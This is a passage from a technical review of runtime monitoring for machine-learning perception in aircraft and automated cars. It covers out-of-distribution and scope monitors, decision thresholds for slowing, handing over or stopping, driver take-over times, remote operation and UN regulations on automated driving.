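Counts of single images don't show whether errors persist, which is what matters most during a landing. An aircraft can ignore one bad image if the next is good, but it can't ignore the errors if the network misreads the runway throughout the landing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore recommends also evaluating monitors within the whole system. Simulators let researchers run the same scenario with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

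### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with artificial fog, brightness, noise and two types of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the changes, and the researchers compared only the other two. Some of the results were:

| Alteration | Errors with no monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor: errors left | Its availability cost | Scope monitor: errors left | Its availability cost |
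|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

In heavy fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95% of images, which left undetected errors in only 1.2%. The rejected images included nearly all of the 70.7% that the network got right. Using both monitors cut undetected errors to 0.9% of images but raised the share that the network got right and the monitors rejected to 67.2%.

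Whether that loss of availability is a fault depends on which region the monitor is meant to protect. The ODD excludes fog, so rejecting a foggy image is correct under the ODD even if the network would have found the runway. Here the image check made up for the missing weather sensor. The availability measure counts the rejection as a loss because it depends only on whether the network was right.

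Under heavy noise, the scope monitor left 76.9% of images with undetected errors. It relies on signals from the network it is checking, and the noise disturbs those signals too. The image check also missed most of the errors from medium frosted blur, which evidently left the four image properties within their usual ranges.

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that people specify operating conditions according to what humans find difficult, such as fog or rain, which may not be as hard for a neural network. The figures for the runway images support this, since the lightest noise caused more errors than the heaviest fog. Ryan and McDermid suggest examining a trained network to find its actual limits, then designing monitors for those. They say they don't know how feasible this is, and retraining the network could change the limits.

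In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal signals of a runway-finding network into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content (such as runway edges and markings) if it behaved the same way across four sources of images, and as style (such as haze and colour) if it depended on the source. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly content, to assess whether the network has recognised enough of the runway for its answer to be usable.

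The monitor scored an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set, meaning it ranked a random bad image as worse than a random good one 96% of the time. That is a good score, but it doesn't measure how much availability the system would lose by rejecting good images. If the scores of good and bad images followed normal distributions of equal width, catching 95% of the bad images would still mean rejecting about 20% of the good ones.

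### An air taxi with tape on its lens

The German Aerospace Center tested similar checks in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone in place of an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing pad. They used a neural network to detect people in images from a downward-facing camera. The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical, inside an area defined by satellite positioning.

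The researchers made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. For images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

Unlike the runway cone, these limits separated good performance from bad, probably partly because the researchers deliberately flew far outside them, at a height of 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°, where people look very different. A test just beyond the limits, at 55 m for example, would probably show a smaller effect. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and a monitor that checks only height, speed, angle and position can't detect those misses.

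The researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 on the normal flights within the ODD. A threshold between those two values would have separated the flights perfectly, but this was an easy test because it used only one, very strong blur. The choice of properties also matters a lot, since brightness, saturation and entropy would have missed the blur.

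Checking each property separately can also miss unusual combinations. Torens and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measured properties, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Suppose two properties usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of about 2. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is about 9. Checking each property separately would not distinguish the two images, although the second is far more unusual.

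### Estimating the chance of being out of scope

The monitors described so far accept or reject an input. The uncertainty wrappers mentioned earlier, which Kläs and Sembach described in 2019, instead estimate the probability that the model is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* explains that wrappers separate three sources of uncertainty: the model's ordinary errors, poor input quality, and use outside the intended conditions, which the paper calls the application scope. This scope is closer to an ODD than to the model scope above, because it depends on what the engineers intended.

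The estimated error rate has to be an upper limit at a stated level of confidence. If a model made five errors in 1,000 tests under similar conditions, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the wrapper should report about 1.05%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing the conditions more finely makes each estimate more specific but leaves fewer tests to support it.

The wrapper checks the scope using whatever evidence it has. In the earlier example of the German stop signs, a satellite position can show that the car has crossed into France, but not that Germany has redesigned the sign. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* accounts for such changes with a probability that grows over time, based on where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed.

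Suppose the detector fails in 0.5% of cases within its scope, and the chance of an outdated sign grows by 0.1 percentage points a month. After a year, the chance of being out of scope is 1.2%, and the earlier bound on the chance of failure rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. The engineers can use that figure to decide when to retrain the detector. But it is a fleet average, so it is the same whether a car faces a new sign or an old one. An image monitor might tell the two apart, but it wouldn't provide a justified probability.

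### Conditions missing from the list

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data. Aviation engineers already specify a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. Each subsystem, down to the individual learned model, then gets its own part of the envelope.

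In one example, a component used during take-off has to work from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft, at up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound). The engineers have too little data from below sea level, so they limit the model inside the component to 0 ft and above. The component must then detect lower altitudes and use another method there. The gap in the training data thus becomes an explicit altitude limit that an ordinary sensor can check.

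The paper sorts the data that a model may meet into categories. For the take-off model, they are:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
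| Inlier | Bad data that an error has moved inside the ODD | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the listed limits, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Some corner cases can't occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft would have to be standing on a runway, and no airport is that high. An outlier may mean the specification is wrong. Cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the component has to serve them, the engineers need to raise the limit and collect more data.

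Inliers and novelties are the dangerous categories because both pass a check of the listed limits. For example, if the car's software recorded a visibility of 500 ft as 500 m, the monitor would accept the reading even though the true visibility was 152 m. Comparing the reading with one from a different kind of sensor could expose the error.

Novelty is harder to deal with. In the aviation example, the specification omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds to the wrong situation. (The paper's example exaggerates the effect, since air 30°C warmer than usual at that height would lower the Mach number by only about 5%.) Kaakai and colleagues argue that a running system may be unable to detect novelty, because engineers who knew how to detect the missing condition would already have added it to the ODD. They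 put more trust in a careful search for parameters during development, though a monitor may still detect model output outside its permitted range.

That argument is convincing for a model whose only inputs are altitude and Mach number, since these don't indicate the temperature. It is weaker for cameras. The air taxi's ODD didn't include tape on the lens, but the tape clearly affected the image, so a monitor could have rejected the image even if no one had anticipated tape.

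### Asking a vision-language model

A general-purpose model that can describe images might recognise conditions that no one has built a detector for. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this with 232 road conditions and features, from types of lane marking to hail. They collected 10 images of each and prompted four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to name what was present. None of the models had special training for the task.

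The wording of the request made a large difference to accuracy. With a plain list of all 232 terms, GPT-4o named the right one in 40% of images. When the researchers split the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and told the model how to reason about each, the figure rose to 73%. Making the model check its own answers reduced it to 36%.

| Model | All concepts | Weather |
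|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

The weather figures come from only 120 images, so the differences between the top three could be due to chance. Each image also had just one label, so the test couldn't be used to measure how often a model reported a condition that wasn't there. On a second dataset with simpler categories, such as roads and buildings, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled objects, but 18% of its reports were false. A false report could make a car stop needlessly.

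Ünal and colleagues conclude that these models, which missed 27% of conditions, can't be the only ODD sensor in a car. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test images were chosen to show each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, and images from a car's camera at dusk would be harder. The researchers see a more immediate use in checking a route before the car drives it, when a person can correct the models' mistakes.

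## When should an unsure system slow down, hand over or stop?

The car's readings, forecasts and image checks may not establish whether it is inside its ODD, but it still has to act. It can carry on, slow down, ask a person to take over, or stop. The best choice depends on how likely the car is to be outside its ODD and how bad each mistake would be. Some of these actions take so long that the car has to begin them while conditions are still good.

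### Comparing the costs

Let p be the chance that the car is outside its ODD, and let an unnecessary stop cost 1. Suppose that over the next minute:

- continuing costs nothing if the car is inside and 100 on average if it is outside, so its expected cost is 100p
- slowing costs 0.1 in lost time, plus 20 if the car is outside, because a crash is then less likely and less severe, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 20p
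- stopping costs 1 either way

| p | Continue | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4% | 4.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.10 | 1 |

Continuing and slowing have the same expected loss when 100p = 0.1 + 20p, which gives p = 0.125%. Slowing and stopping have the same expected loss when 0.1 + 20p = 1, which gives p = 4.5%. The car should slow down when p is between those two values and stop when it is above 4.5%. The alarm that was right only 4.7% of the time would just justify stopping. A car that could only continue or stop would have a single threshold, at 1%.

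With the normal error model and a flat prior, these thresholds mean that the car continues if the reading is 246 m or more, slows if it is 226 to 245 m and stops if it is 225 m or less.

The weights given to each outcome are invented, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own. The figure of 100 is an average over every way of being outside the ODD, including many that do no harm. If continuing outside the ODD for a minute led to a crash one time in 1,000, a figure of 100 would imply that a crash was 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

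The lower threshold is also much harder to get right, because it depends on very rare sensor errors. Suppose again that one reading in 100 comes from a faulty state with a standard deviation of 60 m. The reading at which the car should stop rises by less than 1 m, but the reading at which it can safely continue at full speed rises from about 245 to 269 m. Evidence about failures can improve the estimate of p. Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* describes a Bayesian model that uses what engineers learned in testing to issue warnings on the road.

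The rule also leaves out the chance to learn more. At p = 10% it selects stopping, but suppose that 5 s of slow driving would settle the question. Those 5 s add a loss of about 0.18, and the car would then have to stop one time in 10, which adds 0.1. The total of 0.28 is well below the loss from stopping at once. This works only if the doubt comes from random error, not from the sensor's offset.

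### How slow is slow enough?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, point out that most speed limits for bad weather are based on what human drivers can see. They instead choose the speed at which the car's stopping distance equals the range of its lidar in the current rain. As a precaution, their stopping distance allows for the possibility that the car is still accelerating while it reacts. The final limit is either this speed or the speed at which the tyres would start to float on the water, whichever is lower.

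Suppose a car takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and has a friction coefficient of 0.5. A lidar range of 100 m then allows a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a range of 60 m allows 18 m/s (65 km/h). The method assumes that rainfall determines the range, so a car that underestimates the rain will drive too fast. Engineers can compensate for this by using the shortest range consistent with the rain reading.

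### When stopping is dangerous

A stop on a wide hard shoulder and a stop in the fast lane have very different costs. Only the cost of stopping changes in this table:

| Place | Cost of stopping | Slow when p is | Stop when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty car park | 0.1 | Never | Above 0.1% |
| Road with a wide hard shoulder | 1 | 0.125% to 4.5% | Above 4.5% |
| Busy lane with no shoulder | 5 | 0.125% to 24.5% | Above 24.5% |
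| Narrow tunnel | 21 | Above 0.125% | Never |

Fog makes the comparison harder because it makes both driving and standing still dangerous. If the loss from stopping is 1 + 15p instead of 1, the threshold for stopping rises from 4.5% to 18%.

Engineers often treat a stop as the safe default, and SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition requires the vehicle to be stopped. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a manoeuvre made without assessing the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk". Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car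 braked no harder than a human would.

The car can often reduce the loss from stopping by choosing where to stop. Suppose it is in the busy lane with p at 10%, and a lay-by is one minute ahead. Stopping at once carries a loss of 5. Driving slowly to the lay-by and stopping there carries a loss of 3.1, made up of 2.1 for the minute of driving and 1 for the stop. Ten minutes of slow driving at the same risk would carry a loss of 21, so the same reasoning does not justify finishing the journey. The car can make this comparison only if it knows where the next safe stopping place is. Otherwise, it may have to choose between two bad options.

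### When nobody knows p

Under a worst-case rule, the car takes the action whose highest possible loss is lowest. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the highest losses are 100 for continuing, 20.1 for slowing and 1 for stopping. The car should therefore stop, and by the same rule it should not have set out.

The rule becomes more useful if the engineers can limit p to a range. If they can show that p is at most 8%, the worst costs are 8 for continuing, 1.7 for slowing and 1 for stopping, so stopping is still the best choice under the rule, even though p might be zero.

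A less cautious alternative is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best action the car could have taken if it had known p. With p between 0 and 8%, the largest regret is 1 for stopping (if p was zero) and 0.7 for slowing (if p was 8%), so the car should slow down. Once p could be above 9.5%, the car should stop under this rule too.

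A worst-case rule doesn't always lead to a stop, because stopping has a worst case too. If a lorry might be close behind in the fog, and being hit by it would mean a loss of 50, slowing has the lower worst-case loss even when p is unknown. If an engineer counts every danger of driving on but only the average loss from stopping, the rule will favour stopping from the outset.

### Asking early enough

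A person who has been reading needs time to take over. Suppose that takes 10 s and visibility is falling by 2 m each second. Visibility will fall by 20 m in that time, so the car has to make its request at a true 220 m if the person is to have control by 200 m. The sensor may read 30 m too high, so the car has to ask at a reading of 250 m:

reading at request = 200 + fall per second × (take-over time + delay) + error bound

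If averaging delays the request by 5 s, visibility drops by another 10 m and the limit rises to 260 m. But averaging n readings with independent errors cuts the random part of the error bound from 20 m to 20/√n m. If the car takes one reading a second, the average lags by (n − 1)/2 seconds.

| Readings averaged | Lag | Request at, if the error bound stays at 30 m | Request at, if random errors cancel |
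|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 250 m | 250 m |
| 5 | 2 s | 254 m | 243 m |
| 11 | 5 s | 260 m | 246 m |
| 31 | 15 s | 280 m | 264 m |

In this fog, a short average helps a little if the errors are independent, and a long one makes matters worse in either case.

The person may also not respond. If the car then has to brake gently to a stop before leaving its ODD, braking from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes another 15 s. In thickening fog, the first request now has to come at a true visibility of 250 m and a reading of 280 m, even though the manufacturer specified a limit of 200 m.

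Asking at 280 m regardless of the trend would be a nuisance in steady fog, where visibility might stay at 270 m all afternoon. The car can reduce needless requests by estimating how fast visibility is changing. The sensor's offset doesn't affect this estimate, but random errors do. The estimate can be off by 4 m per second if the two readings are 10 s apart, and by about 0.7 m per second if they are a minute apart. But if visibility is falling at 2 m per second, it will drop 120 m during that minute.

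None of this helps with a sudden fog bank on a clear road, which the visibility sensor can't detect in advance.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A monitor that reacts to a single low reading is fast but raises many false alarms. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but adds delay. A cumulative-sum test, a method from factory quality control, usually balances the two better than a limit on single readings.

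Suppose the engineers want to ignore steady visibility of 215 m and quickly detect a drop to 195 m. They take the midpoint, 205 m, and keep a running score. Each reading r below 205 m raises the score by the difference, each reading above it lowers the score, and the score never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 205 − rₜ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen level, say 35. Successive readings of 201, 188, 196 and 190 m bring the score to 4, 21, 30 and 45, so the alarm sounds at the fourth reading.

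With one reading a second and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 m, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms at 215 m | Delay after a drop to 195 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 minutes | 3 s |
| 35 | 1.6 hours | 4 s |
| 45 | 12 hours | 5 s |
| 55 | 3.6 days | 6 s |

Each extra second of delay makes false alarms about seven times rarer. A limit on single readings would have to be about 179 m to match the false-alarm rate in the second row, and the average delay would then be 17 s instead of 4 s.

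But the test is very sensitive to a sensor offset. If the sensor reads 10 m too high, a true 195 m looks like 205 m, and readings no longer push the score in either direction. The average delay at a level of 35 rises from 4 to about 22 s. If the sensor reads 10 m too low, false alarms at a true 215 m come every 22 s instead of every 1.6 hours. The engineers therefore have to choose the midpoint for the worst offset they expect and accept more false alarms from cars with accurate sensors. Errors that persist from one reading to the next cause similar trouble, because the score counts the same mistake several times.

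### Preventing repeated switching

If visibility stays close to a limit, random error can make the result switch repeatedly between "within the limit" and "outside the limit". Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system with a 250 ms limit on the delay of its data connection, where the actual delay hovers around that value. They leave the problem to future research, perhaps in control engineering.

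Control engineers commonly use two limits, so that the car leaves automated driving at one visibility reading and resumes it only at a higher one. With a single limit of 230 m, a true visibility of 230 m and readings with a standard deviation of 10 m, a car that checks once a second would switch every 2 s on average. If it instead leaves below 230 m and resumes at 260 m, the rapid switching stops at a true visibility of 230 m. At 245 m, however, the car would still switch about every 15 s, because each limit is only one and a half standard deviations away. Raising the re-entry limit to 290 m increases the shortest average time between switches in steady fog to about 12 minutes. Averaging 11 readings would practically end the switching even with a re-entry limit of 260 m, if the errors in the readings are independent.

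A wide gap between the two limits keeps the feature off in conditions it could handle. It also means that two identical cars side by side in the same fog may be in different modes, because one came from clear air and the other from thicker fog. A specification with two limits therefore has to state how the car's recent history affects whether the feature may be on, since the current reading alone isn't enough to decide.

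Repeated switching is worse when a person is involved. A driver who puts down a book to take over, hands control back to the car, and is then asked to take over again is likely to switch the feature off.

### How quickly do people take over?

The 10 s in the example is a guess at take-over time, which researchers have measured many times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies in the best-known summary, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s, measured from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

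Comparisons within studies showed what makes people slower:

| Difference | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Second take-over instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | 1.41 s shorter |
| Request could be anticipated | 0.54 s shorter |

The last two rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

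The first row is easy to misread because a long take-over time may be a sign of care. People with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2021 paper, cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 s to take-over time. A driver who is asked 5 s earlier therefore takes over with about 4 s more to spare.

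Whether 10 s is generous depends on how many people need longer, which the average of 2.72 s alone does not show. Suppose take-over times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a mean of 2.72 s, about one person in 1,000 needs more than 10 s if the standard deviation is 1.3 s, and about one in 40 does if it is 2.72 s. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time. Only five of the studies used a real car, most participants took over more than once, and the averages leave out people who never responded.

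Some drivers take longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-urgent requests in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s. To give the slowest driver in that study enough time, the car in the thickening fog would have to ask at a reading of about 281 m.

### How much time do they need?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and recommends adding a buffer to the predicted take-over time. In the studies it tabulates, the average take-over time was 2.65 s, and the recommended warning left a further 6.00 s on average. The total of 8.65 s is close to the 10 s in the example.

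The 6 s buffer may be too short. Eight of the ten studies behind it recommended a warning at least as long as the longest they had tested. An experiment that compares 4 s with 7 s can show that 7 s is better, but not that it is enough. Among the few studies that tried much longer warnings, one tested 3 to 60 s and recommended 10 s, while older drivers in another preferred 45 s over 15 s.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a warning can come too early. Drivers who see no reason for a request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers expect results to improve as the warning gets longer and then slowly decline, but they present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. The fog example makes it plausible, because when the true visibility is 250 m, the driver may look out and see a usable road.

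They prefer a warning time that adapts to the driver, which would require predicting how long this person will need to take over at that moment. Sensors in the seat, wheel and pedals can help, as can a camera that follows the driver's gaze. Predicting too short a time for a sleepy driver is dangerous, so part of the buffer has to cover prediction errors.

### What happens after the driver takes over?

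A quick response can still be a poor one. Some of the fastest responses in Zhang and colleagues' collection involved hard braking or steering, because drivers had so little time. Researchers therefore measure how well drivers respond as well as how quickly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for example, used nine simulated scenarios and assessed drivers by their reaction times, their own ratings and objective measures of how well they took over.

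Wang and Zhou studied 16,446 take-overs on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 events in which the car was just following its lane or another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031 events, the minimum time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

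In most of these cases, the situation got worse after the driver took control. The drivers may not have caused this, because a car that is closing in takes time to slow down whoever is braking, and there was no comparison group in which the assistance stayed on. The conflict ended within 5 s in about three-quarters of cases, with a median of 2.1 s. But a manufacturer that counts a handover as complete when the driver touches the brake will stop measuring too soon.

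These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and mostly took over without being asked. People who have been allowed to look away would probably do worse. Practice may help. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) recorded 304 take-over attempts by 104 people and found that those who had taken over before were less likely to respond dangerously late, but that this experience did not make requested take-overs feel less demanding.

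### Showing drivers that the system is unsure

A car could show its driver how uncertain it is before it needs help. Liang and colleagues recommend presenting the time available to take over as an uncertain estimate, for example "8 to 15 seconds" instead of a countdown from 10. They argue on ethical grounds that drivers who have to act as a backup should know the system's limits. They don't present experimental evidence that such a display makes take-overs safer.

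The take-over studies give some indirect support for early notice. If the notice made a person put down a phone and expect a request, it might save part of the 1.33 s that holding a device adds and part of the 0.54 s that an unexpected request adds. We can't simply add the two figures, because they come from different experiments and the delays may overlap.

The main argument against early notices is that most would be false alarms. At the lower threshold, the car has a 0.125% chance of being outside its ODD. If it displayed a notice each time it reached that probability, drivers would see about 800 notices for each real exit and would soon ignore them. The car can slow down at this point without a notice, because the driver doesn't have to do anything. A notice makes more sense when a request to take over is reasonably likely within the next minute, so the display should depend on the forecast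 as well as the current doubt.

A range can also mislead a driver, who may read "8 to 15 seconds" and plan for 15. If the driver must have control within 8 seconds, the car should show only that number and use the range to decide when to ask the driver to take over.

### Handing over to a remote operator

A driverless car can call a remote operator for help. Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD. The connection fails while the operator is guiding the car past workers and barriers, so the operator can no longer stop it. The automated driving system could try to stop it, but it called the operator because its designers did not build it for roadworks.

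Better connections reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the carmaker doesn't control the mobile masts or how many people use them. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a separate ODD for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. A dedicated system in the vehicle could do this. It would have to find a safe place to stop but wouldn't have to complete the journey.

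In one example, the automated system can drive on a motorway at 80 km/h in dry weather. A remote operator can also drive the vehicle in rain, because the vehicle can still stop safely by itself. Neither can drive in snow. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer but refuse it in winter, because handing over to the remote operator would not help in snow.

The costs from the start of this section illustrate the proposal's benefit. Suppose an operator's help costs 0.2, the connection fails in 0.3% of cases, and losing it with no safe way to stop costs 100. Remote help then costs 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is better than stopping at a cost of 1. If the connection fails in 1% of cases, remote help costs 1.2, so the car should stop instead. But if the car can always make a stop that costs 1, even without a connection, remote help costs about 0.2 at either failure rate. Connection quality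 then affects how often the service is interrupted but has little effect on safety.

Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up much of the appeal of remote operation, which companies often present as a way to drive wherever the automated system can't. They also accept that a vehicle with this ability is in effect a Level 4 system. Their paper develops a concept without testing a vehicle, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to build a system that can stop safely in roadworks but not drive through them. The remote ODD also has a boundary, which the vehicle can fail to detect for the same reasons.

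### Restricting the ODD while driving

Stopping may be unnecessary when only part of the system is in doubt. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a thesis from 2018, proposes that the vehicle keep a description of its ODD and shrink it to match what the system can still do. In a paper of the same year, Colwell and colleagues called the smaller set a restricted operational domain:

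restricted domain = { x ∈ ODD : the remaining capabilities are sufficient at x }

Slowing down moves the car to a different point within the set of permitted conditions, while a restriction narrows the set itself, and the car must then find a way to stay inside it.

Suppose a fault reduces the distance at which the car can detect obstacles to 150 m. If grip is unknown, that is enough for speeds up to 25 m/s, so the car can finish its journey at that speed instead of stopping. If a different fault doubles the visibility sensor's possible error to 60 m, the car can continue in clear air if it uses the same 260 m threshold as in snow. Under a fixed ODD, the car would have to stop in both cases.

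Colwell built a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. The prototype is evidence that the approach is feasible, but not that it prevents accidents. Brettin and colleagues describe a related idea by Koopman and colleagues, who divide an ODD into many smaller ones in advance, such as a dry road at 50 km/h or an icy road, each with its own driving style.

When the permitted set shrinks, the car may suddenly be outside it. A car travelling at 30 m/s when its detection range drops to 150 m needs 2.5 s of gentle braking, at 2 m/s², to slow to 25 m/s. Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems studied this problem for a car following another vehicle when the weather changes. A German rule of thumb is that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 45 m at 90 km/h. If rain raises the safe distance to 65 m, the car can gain the missing 20 m in 10 s by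 driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead.

The institute's researchers set two conditions for the car to carry on during that time. It must be able to brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and it must not take too long to become safe again. If it fails either condition, it should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the example, the car could meet the first condition by braking harder than it normally would, but someone has to decide whether 10 s is short enough to meet the second.

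Restriction depends on how well the car can detect and measure its own faults. In the earlier example of the dirty lens, no component detected the error, so the car would not have restricted its driving. Even a detected fault can be hard to measure. If the remaining detection range is 150 m give or take 15%, the car should use the low end, 127.5 m, and drive at no more than about 23 m/s.

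## What do the rules require, and what happened when deployed systems met unclear limits?

UN rules require an automated car to hand over control or stop when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), and one of them sets times for the handover. None of them specifies how accurately the car has to detect that it has left.

### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. A 2022 amendment raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules.

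The car asks the driver to take over by issuing a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on its route, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. Unplanned events are likely to happen at some point but aren't known in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, missing lane markings and bad weather. For unplanned events, the car must issue the demand "upon detection".

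The warning must escalate within 4 s. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 s after the demand began, unless it has a severe fault. The car must also switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for other activities, according to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines, an automotive data service.

Fog counts as an unplanned event. Suppose that visibility is falling by 2 m each second, the driver doesn't respond, and the car in our example brakes from 30 m/s at 2 m/s². If it issues the demand when its sensor reads 200 m, the true visibility at each stage is:

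| Stage | Accurate sensor | Sensor reads 30 m too high |
|---|---|---|
| Demand begins | 200 m | 170 m |
| Braking begins, 10 s later | 180 m | 150 m |
| Car has stopped, 15 s after that | 150 m | 120 m |

The second car has spent 40 s outside its ODD by the time it stops, yet it has met every time limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by having the car ask the driver to take over at a reading of 280 m, as calculated earlier, but the timing rule for unplanned events doesn't require that.

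Regulation 157 sets a minimum distance at which the car must detect other road users. It also requires the manufacturer to have a strategy for weather that reduces the car's detection range, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver. But it sets no tolerance for error in the car's estimate of the weather.

### A safety case instead of a tolerance

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members generally approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their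 own vehicles.

Neither text took effect everywhere that day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notice for Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it should enter into force around the end of January 2027. Countries in the 1998 agreement decide for themselves how much of the global regulation to bring into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

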